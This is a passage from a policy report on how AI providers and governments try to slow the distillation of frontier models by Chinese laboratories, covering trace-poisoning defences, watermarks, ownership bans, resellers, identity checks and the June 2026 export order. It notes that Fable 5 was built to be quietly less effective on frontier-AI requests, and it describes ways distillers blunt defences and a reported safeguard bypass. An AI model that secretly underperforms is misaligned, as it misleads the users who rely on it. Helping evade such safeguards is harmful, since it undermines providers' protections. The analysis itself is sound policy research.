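Here p is the probability that each model gives to the token, τ controls how random the teacher's choices are, ε is the size of the nudge, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The teacher then picks a token at random, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to be picked. A student that learns to imitate these choices moves towards the worsened copy.

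In one test, the teacher still got 70% of problems right, while its students did worse than if they had never trained on its answers. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when its accuracy fell to 20%. The method also worked on a student from a different model family than the stand-in, which matters because a provider won't know which model the distiller is training.

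However, Libon and colleagues report that altering the traces lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20%, a large loss for a commercial product, and the student's by about 40%. They also found that the altered traces often contained repetitive passages, and that simply deleting these significantly improved the student.

Reinforcement learning undid most of the remaining damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on traces from teachers that the defence had made 10%, 30% and 86% less accurate. After reinforcement learning, the students of the 10% and 30% teachers did almost as well as a student trained on clean traces, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and it left the teacher too inaccurate to sell. The researchers think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a real product.

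Later methods are designed to give more protection with less damage. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting the traces after the teacher has produced them. This cut students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. A variant that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the distiller is less likely to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns against judging such methods by the teacher's accuracy alone, because a trace can reach the right answer and still be too unnatural for a customer to use.

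The effect of rewriting is striking, but it may not last through further training. According to Javaheri and colleagues, all the earlier work they knew of measured the student straight after distillation. Distillers can also have the student give more weight to the most instructive traces, which made the defences significantly less effective in a study cited by Libon and colleagues.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers. A 30% loss of quality is unacceptable if it affects every customer, but might be acceptable if it affects only fraudulent accounts. According to SecureWorld, the options include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of argument, and changes of style. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, who could then switch to another account, but say that providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.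 They also report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

Detection is again the weak point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of accounts belong to distillers, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of all other accounts. More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would then belong to innocent customers, who would have no way of knowing that their answers were degraded.

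Anthropic has already dropped a practice similar to the one the agencies advise, after customers objected. When it released Fable 5, it disclosed in its technical documentation that the model would, without notice, be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. This was separate from the distillation safeguard, which users could see. After the outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the switch to a weaker model visible, as Willison reported.

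### Watermarks

A watermark might help to prove that someone had trained a model on another model's answers, though it would not prevent the training. The provider slightly biases its model's choice of words towards a secret pattern that readers won't notice but a statistical test can detect in enough text. A student model trained on many such answers may pick up the bias, and testing its output could then show which model it was trained on. Since the bias can be small, the answers should be little worse for ordinary users.

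Javaheri and colleagues doubt that such subtle patterns would survive a determined distiller, because earlier research found that rephrasing a text often removes them. They did not test a watermark, but their own simple method rewrites the teacher's text before training on it, so a distiller might remove the watermark without trying. A faint match would also be weak evidence of covert distillation, since laboratories train on web pages that already contain plenty of text from other companies' models. Watermarks therefore look more useful as supporting evidence in a dispute than as a way to add delay.

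### What researchers and customers lose

The most obvious drawback of summarising a model's reasoning is that users can't read the original. A customer whose AI agent has done something strange can read only a summary of its reasoning, and with Fable 5 even the comments between steps are paraphrased. Researchers trying to understand a model's behaviour have the same problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a real drawback but thinks preventing distillation justifies it. Summaries also have a small benefit, since they can keep passwords and other secrets in the reasoning from leaking.

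Developers have also lost some tools. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because these probabilities help outsiders extract information about a model. Recent Claude models also no longer let users write the beginning of the model's answer, which some other companies still allow.

The safeguards can distort independent testers' results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the API refused flagged Fable 5 prompts outright unless the tester had enabled a fallback, while in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Testers using Claude Code had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered. A tester who missed the switch, or who counted refusals as failures, would underestimate the closed model and could understate the open-weight lag.

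## How much distillation shortens the lag

A company that loses access to a stronger model's answers can still train its own models, so the delay from blocking distillation depends on how much those answers contributed. Nobody has measured this directly. US officials and Anthropic think they contribute a lot, while several people who build open models think the contribution is modest and shrinking.

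### The two views

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but give no figure for the time saved. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The scale shows that the companies wanted the answers, but a company might distil heavily just because it is cheap. Beren says Zyphra distils for much the same reason, since paying human experts for the same kind of data is slower and costs far more.

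Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 Anthropic statement that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese companies to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. A gap of a few months matches the current lag in general ability. Amodei did not estimate what the lag would be without distillation.

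Some advocates of tough action admit they don't know how large the effect is. Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, but describe the amount of capability transferred as "unclear and disputed". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* accepts that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies by skill and laboratory.

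In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), first published by Lawfare, Bahrad Sokhansanj argues for restraint because it is unclear whether distillation substantially improves models near the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones. Sokhansanj notes that, by Anthropic's February count, DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. Sokhansanj would act against fraudulent accounts now and consider stronger measures only if research showed that distillation creates a serious safety risk.

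The DeepSeek comparison looks weaker than it did in July. Anthropic has since reported a much larger campaign by DeepSeek, though it may have come too late to help the models Sokhansanj had in mind. The agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which a count of Claude exchanges leaves out.

Nathan Lambert and Beren doubt that distillation is decisive, because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of a model's final ability. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to produce its own attempts, which a laboratory can't buy from another company's model. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing. Lambert expects distillation's share of the gains to keep falling, as he writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

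Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) similarly argues that Kimi K3's performance came so close to that of the best American models that distillation alone is unlikely to explain it. This is a good argument against the view that Chinese laboratories merely copy, but it is weaker against Amodei, who expects distillation to produce a gap of a few months.

### How much data the companies collected

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. For comparison, the table lists open fine-tuning data sets. The Olmo 3 figure is Lambert's, and the other three come from RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*.

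| Data | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 500 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude, as disclosed in February | 150 to 400 billion |

Lambert's estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the average were 1,000, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, still close to the whole Olmo 3 set. On Lambert's assumption, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the same disclosure would total 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert considers that negligible for a new flagship model, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into smaller models.

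The companies therefore had enough material to make a real difference, but it is unclear how much of it they could use. They used some exchanges only to clean existing data or serve customers, and Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers unexpectedly make a student model worse.

### What a student gains

In the clearest public experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, an open-weight teacher model. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and the easier MATH) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

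| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA's science questions it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training (the first and longest stage of training, on general text) that the students needed to match other models' scores. The estimated reduction was a factor of hundreds or more on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA, so a result from one benchmark is a poor guide to the overall reduction.

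There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. That would not make up for the whole compute shortage at some Chinese companies, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

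Converting a compute saving into months also requires an assumption about how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose, using an invented rate, that they cut it to a third each year. A company with a third of the compute it needs would reach that capability a year late, and a threefold saving from distillation would remove the delay. A company with a tenth of the compute it needs would be about two years late.

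The best open models are only three to four months behind in general ability, so if compute matters this much, something is making up for most of the shortage. Distillation may be a large part of it, but there are other possible causes. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand suggest that Chinese laboratories have obtained more chips, have fewer customers to serve, and concentrate on making one model very good. An engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that it also helps to be catching up instead of advancing the frontier. The published evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes, and it is compatible with distillation saving anything from a few weeks to a year.

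Distillation probably saves the most time when a laboratory enters a new field, where its model may solve no problems until it trains on a teacher model's examples. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. The same may apply to hacking, where the lag is longer than in general ability and where Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable. If so, blocking distillation of a few dangerous skills could delay those skills more than a general defence would lengthen the overall lag.

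A student model can keep improving after distillation, so it is not necessarily limited to its teacher's level. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. This is only weak evidence that a student can pass its teacher, because Anthropic may have used a version of Opus that it never released. But it shows how a company with strong training of its own could use distillation to help it overtake a rival's public model.

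### Copied style and published methods

Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. A model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's style along with its reasoning. Lambert thinks the laboratories worked around the API's restrictions to get Claude's full reasoning, and that training on it caused this behavior. If so, the behavior is good evidence that a laboratory trained on Claude's text, but it doesn't show how much the training improved the model's abilities.

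A copied style may also have come through another model. The American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi had picked up habits from Claude, Inkling could have inherited some without its developer using Claude. A laboratory cut off from closed models could likewise still distil from open ones. It would lose the advantage of the best closed teacher over the best open one, which may be small for skills that open models already have. Lambert adds that open models may be easier to distil from.

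Lambert doubts the agencies' claim that Claude Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3, because Fable 5 came out too late. Fable 5 was available by early June and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, leaving only a few weeks. That could be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but hardly for a long programme of reinforcement learning after it. Both accounts could therefore be nearly right if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it. Timing can sometimes rule out a teacher model, but it does not settle this dispute, and neither side has published evidence that would.

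In their own technical reports, the laboratories give more credit to methods other than distillation. As Beren points out, DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model with no fine-tuning on reasoning examples. It was less efficient and its behaviour was somewhat odd, but it worked. Beren adds that a laboratory can have a model attempt each problem many times and then fine-tune it on its own best answers. In Beren's experience, teams seldom get stuck because they lack a starting point, and have more trouble building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on.

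These reports show that a laboratory can train a model without a teacher model, but not that the released models were trained that way. A company that broke another's terms of service by distilling its model has an obvious reason not to report it. Even a company that tries to keep other models' reasoning out of its training data will find it hard, because so much of that reasoning is now on the web. Beren doubts that Microsoft fully succeeded when it tried with a recent model.

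### Why similar scores can mislead

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). These models may be less capable than they appear, because a company that distills a model chooses which questions to ask it and can choose ones that resemble well-known tests. The distilled model may then score nearly as well as the original on those tests but lack much of its broader knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

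In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) describes how Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth to twelfth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index after the index was revised in late October. The new version has harder reasoning problems, real software and research tasks, and more private questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 points on it, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Closed models released since the earlier ranking may explain part of the fall, but an 18-point gap is hard to reconcile with near parity. Florian Brand noticed something similar when using Kimi K3 for programming. Its code was simple and readable, but OpenAI's Codex found rare cases that it didn't handle.

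Similar scores can also hide how much a company depends on its teacher. Wildeford and Bearman compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A model that learned partly from Claude can make its developer seem more capable of independent research than the developer is. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied on its own research would catch up, while one that relied on distillation would run short of better teachers.

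### Evidence that would settle the question

The past record of the gap fits both views. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the American lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. In 2026, Kimi K3 came within 5 points of Claude Fable 5. The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, so the lead grew in 2025 while the campaigns were expanding and shrank in 2026 when they were larger still. SCSP, a think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, cautions that the convergence does not show what caused it.

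A better test would be to see whether the lag grows once distillers lose access, but they have not lost it yet. American laboratories tightened their controls after DeepSeek's early distillation, but a House committee found that Chinese companies kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

The tighter defences of autumn 2026 have not visibly lengthened the lag so far. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first model with Anthropic's check for edited conversations, and Kimi K3.1 Pro took about a month less to match it than Kimi K3 had taken to match an earlier model. But Moonshot could have trained on answers it collected over the summer, and older accounts were exempt from the check, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a full cut-off would do.

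Later releases will be more informative, but harder to interpret. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months and attributes it to export controls and the distillation crackdown. If the lag reaches nine months, the total will not show how much each contributed. Comparing skills might help, because a shortage of chips should slow progress in all of them, while blocked answers should mainly slow progress in the skills that closed developers protect. A longer lag in hacking would not by itself show that blocked answers were the cause, since AISI was already measuring one through most of 2025.

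A controlled experiment would avoid these problems. A laboratory could train two copies of a strong base model, one on a closed frontier model's answers and the other only on data from open models, paid experts and its own attempts. The extra compute the second copy needed to match the first on private tests would directly measure what closed teachers contribute. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open models could provide the same help. The published experiments use either small students or, like DeepSeek's, an open teacher, and nobody has yet published one with a closed teacher near the frontier.

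## Refusing API access to firms controlled by rival states

Technical defences make a model's answers less useful to a distiller who already has an account. Providers can also refuse to give a customer an account because of its country, its owners or missing proof of identity, and a government can order them to. A laboratory that can't get a closed model's answers has to train on those of weaker models or rely on its own methods, which should delay its open-weight models. How long depends largely on whether it can buy the same answers elsewhere.

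### Blocking by country

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not on OpenAI's list of supported countries in 2024, but developers there were still reaching its API. OpenAI announced that it would do more to block this traffic from 9 July, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

Chinese companies competed for the developers who were about to lose access. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, Baidu offered 50 million free tokens, Alibaba Cloud offered 22 million, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) offered 150 million across two models. These offers don't show how many developers switched, but the block clearly gave Chinese laboratories a chance to win customers.

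The block also did not apply to Microsoft, which has its own right to sell OpenAI's models. Liu and Osawa reported in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China* that three Chinese customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, confirmed they could use the models. Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that Microsoft later closed the service to individuals in mainland China because of local regulations but kept it open to companies.

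### Testing who owns the customer

A Chinese company can get round a country block by buying through a subsidiary abroad. Companies were doing this with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began refusing any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a region where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The rule also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

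If a Chinese company wholly owns a software firm in Singapore, a country block allows the firm access because of its location, but the ownership rule excludes it. Other ownership structures are harder to judge, as these invented cases show.

| Who owns the Singapore firm | Over the 50% line? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese parent owns 100% | Yes | Nothing |
| A Chinese parent and a Singaporean partner own 50% each | No | The parent may still have control, for example by appointing most of the board |
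| A Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the firm | Depends on the method | Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, but the parent controls a majority at each step |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies own 30% each | Probably | The wording suggests adding the stakes together but doesn't say so |
| A Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns 100% | No | The 50% line counts only companies, so the answer turns on whether the owner is under Chinese control |
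| A parent that has moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore owns 100% | Depends on the definition | "Headquartered" could refer to the registered office, the senior managers or most of the staff |

The general wording about control lets Anthropic refuse a firm that falls just below the ownership threshold, but it also makes it harder for customers to know whether they are covered. The US government's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips uses a different test. It covers companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This test is simpler to apply to the holding company but less clear for the firm with two 30% owners, since neither is obviously its parent.

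Either test requires the provider to know who the shareholders are, which it can't learn from a company name and a payment card. Both tests also exclude firms that have no interest in training a model. Anthropic's reason for such a broad rule is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want.

### Buying the same models from Microsoft

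Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to sell to companies in China, but Microsoft sets its own policy for OpenAI's models. *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Ford and Hawkins, June 2026) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on course to spend over $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group, which like ByteDance train their own models, were also large customers.

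Microsoft imposes some limits. Under its agreements with OpenAI, it keeps OpenAI's models out of Chinese data centres for fear of theft, so Chinese customers connect to servers in places such as Singapore. It doesn't sell Anthropic's models in China at all. It also uses automated monitoring to stop customers building competing products, but Ford and Hawkins found that it watches Chinese customers no more closely than others. What the Chinese companies do with the models is unclear, though much of the spending supports their expansion outside China.

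OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms are distilling its models. ByteDance and Microsoft still entered advanced talks in November for ByteDance to spend about $500 million more, mostly on OpenAI models, as The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Microsoft should not make the sale, and the committee asked the company for a briefing (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026)).

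*ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) points out that The Information didn't report that ByteDance itself had distilled OpenAI's models. The open-weight lag currently depends on Moonshot's and Z.ai's models, so the deal would affect it mainly if ByteDance released the weights of a leading model or if other laboratories obtained the OpenAI models' answers. People whose main aim is to keep Chinese companies behind American ones have a stronger reason to object to the deal.

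### Resellers and shared accounts

Companies that can't buy API access openly can use resellers, which in China are often called "transfer stations". According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, these resellers buy access abroad and pass their customers' requests through it, while other sellers offer ready-made accounts on shopping sites and messaging apps. When a company goes through a transfer station, the provider sees only the reseller's accounts.

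Anthropic found one of these networks running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated requests to disguise it. The networks also spread their accounts across other companies' cloud platforms, so a ban on one platform left the rest working.

A House committee investigation in April 2026 found that major customers of such services included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading Chinese universities, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The same report found that individuals were buying access on the shopping site Taobao, where top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions.

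Most of these buyers are probably not distillers. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* argues that Anthropic and the US government misread the market by treating it as a tool of a few laboratories. The market is much larger, and many buyers are ordinary developers who want Claude at as little as a tenth of the official price. Academic researchers also use unofficial access, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes to regional blocks and high prices. Many of these researchers are in countries where the providers don't sell.

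This wider demand helps the distillers by keeping the resellers in business and providing ordinary traffic in which to hide their own. Selling directly to harmless Chinese customers might shrink the resellers' market, but providers would then have to tell those customers apart from the laboratories.

### Checking customers' identity

Identity checks can make bans last longer. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some consumer users for government identification and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users must show the original document and that Anthropic may ban accounts created from unsupported locations.

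A passport shows who opened an account but not who is using it or who employs the user. A reseller can therefore pay people elsewhere to pass the identity check. Anthropic says a check usually takes under five minutes. At five minutes each, verifying 20,000 accounts would take those people about 1,700 hours in total.

Suppose identity checks cost a reseller an extra $20 per account, an invented figure. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, so the checks would have added $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. That is probably too little to deter a laboratory that would otherwise have to pay human experts. But if Anthropic had banned each account after 100 exchanges, instead of the average of nearly 700, the checks would have added 20 cents per exchange. Identity checks are therefore a stronger deterrent when the provider detects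 distillation quickly.

Cloud companies could also ask business customers for registration and ownership records, and ask resellers to name the people they serve. The reseller networks already operate across several platforms, so strict checks by Anthropic alone would push them towards the others. The US chip rule of November 2026 is a precedent, as it requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

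The burden of these checks would fall mostly on honest customers. Every small company would have to submit its ownership records and wait for someone to review them, and more people would have to provide passports and face scans. Some would fail because of problems such as a blurry photo or a temporary paper document. The checks also wouldn't stop people from using stolen API keys, because those keys belong to customers who have already passed. They wouldn't affect sales like Microsoft's to ByteDance either, because Microsoft already knows who the customer is.

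### The June 2026 order

The strictest refusal so far came from the US government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary.

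The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The term covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as Harvard Law Review notes, so the rule applied inside the country too, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

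Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The identity checks it had begun in April covered only some accounts, and the order took effect immediately. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. The order was not about distillation. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws, and in one case write code to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow and minor bypass in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later reported that several weaker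 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but it left Fable 5 under the licence rule. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious bypasses.

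The government's power to do this is doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no code or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that authority. One provision that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered the whole world. The department often sends private letters that restrict sales to named buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

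A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required consultation process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The shutdown probably slowed distillation of these two models for 19 days, because resellers couldn't sell access while the models were offline. It also supports Nathan Lambert's doubt that Moonshot had time to train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, since those 19 days fell between Fable 5's launch and Kimi K3's unveiling in July.

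### What customers turned to, and who was shut out

The easiest replacements for Fable 5 were Anthropic's older models, which still worked, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic named as able to find the same flaws. Z.ai launched a new Chinese alternative, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, and cited the order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers switched. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so the order publicized the model but didn't improve it.

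In August, a group of senators warned that the administration's unpredictable approach was strengthening the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Their concern is reasonable, because a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever a government or provider decides. More users could also bring a Chinese laboratory money and feedback for its next model, which might shorten the lag that a refusal is supposed to lengthen. Nobody has measured this effect, and a short shutdown in June is unlikely to have changed much by itself.

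Security workers were among those who lost access. Three days into the shutdown, about 100 security leaders signed a letter saying the order had taken the best models from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Their complaint is strongest for Fable 5, because ordinary security teams had to wait until July to get it back, while some organisations that defend critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 after two weeks.

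A nationality rule also creates work for every customer with foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI. An American hospital, for example, might have to stop some of its doctors from using a tool that their colleagues use. An ownership rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the nationality of a customer's employees.

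Refusing customers also costs money. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule could reduce its revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Microsoft would give up more than $1 billion a year by refusing ByteDance alone. That is a small part of Microsoft's revenue, but a large sum to give up if a competitor would take the business.

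### Whether partial denial still adds time

Access restrictions can slow a distiller down even if it can get around them. A laboratory that buys access through resellers has to replace banned accounts, check whether it is getting the model it paid for, and cope with interruptions. Interruptions should do the most harm when a laboratory uses a closed model to grade its own model's attempts, because that kind of training needs a steady supply of scores.

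Some recent reporting supports this view. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American AI companies were cracking down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. But the crackdown covers both chips and model access, so any slowdown will be hard to attribute to either one.

However, if Chinese developers can buy Claude from resellers for a tenth of what Americans pay, the restrictions haven't made it expensive. The discount may not last, because part of the supply comes from stolen keys and fraudulent accounts, some of which better checks could stop. But a laboratory that wants to copy one narrow skill may need only about 10,000 transcripts, so it could succeed even if providers blocked most of its requests. Partial blocking should do more against the larger campaigns, which used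 tens of millions of exchanges.

In the invented example based on Commey's model, halving the rate of distillation added two months to an eight-month wait. Current restrictions probably achieve less than that, given how much the laboratories still collected over the summer of 2026. The most obvious improvement would be for all sellers of frontier models to apply the same ownership test. Otherwise a laboratory that one company refuses can switch to another, as Z.ai did when Claude's safeguards hindered it.

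## Laws and sanctions against extraction

A provider that catches a distiller can close its accounts, but it can't punish the company behind them or stop it from opening more. Several American proposals would have the government impose penalties, which could lengthen the lag by persuading laboratories to give up distillation or by making chips, money and customers harder to get for those that continue.

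### Why existing law fits poorly

The leading closed providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive, but those terms are a contract and bind only those who accepted them. A laboratory that goes through a reseller, or buys transcripts from a data vendor as SenseTime did, may never have agreed to anything. If it did agree, the provider can sue, but it could collect damages from a company in Beijing only if the company had assets that an American court could reach or if a Chinese court was willing to enforce the judgment. The think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) concludes in *AI Distillation Attacks* (March 2026) that the companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because they expected the consequences to be trivial.

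Copyright is unlikely to help against extraction. American copyright protects only work by human authors, so text that a model writes on its own is probably not protected. Providers' terms also generally give the customer whatever rights exist in the answers.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) considers two other statutes probably too weak against large, state-affiliated campaigns. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, so it fits the use of a stolen API key better than a paid account whose owner breaks the rules. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects secrets, but providers sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. The reasoning that providers hide looks more like a secret.

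If distillation counted as trade-secret theft, the government could already impose heavy sanctions. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, the president must identify foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant trade-secret theft that threatens national security, and must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. The law also covers anyone who provides significant support for the theft, which could include resellers. The government first used the law in February 2026, against targets other than DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. IAPS wants officials to consider using it against those three companies, but concedes that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

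### The White House memorandum

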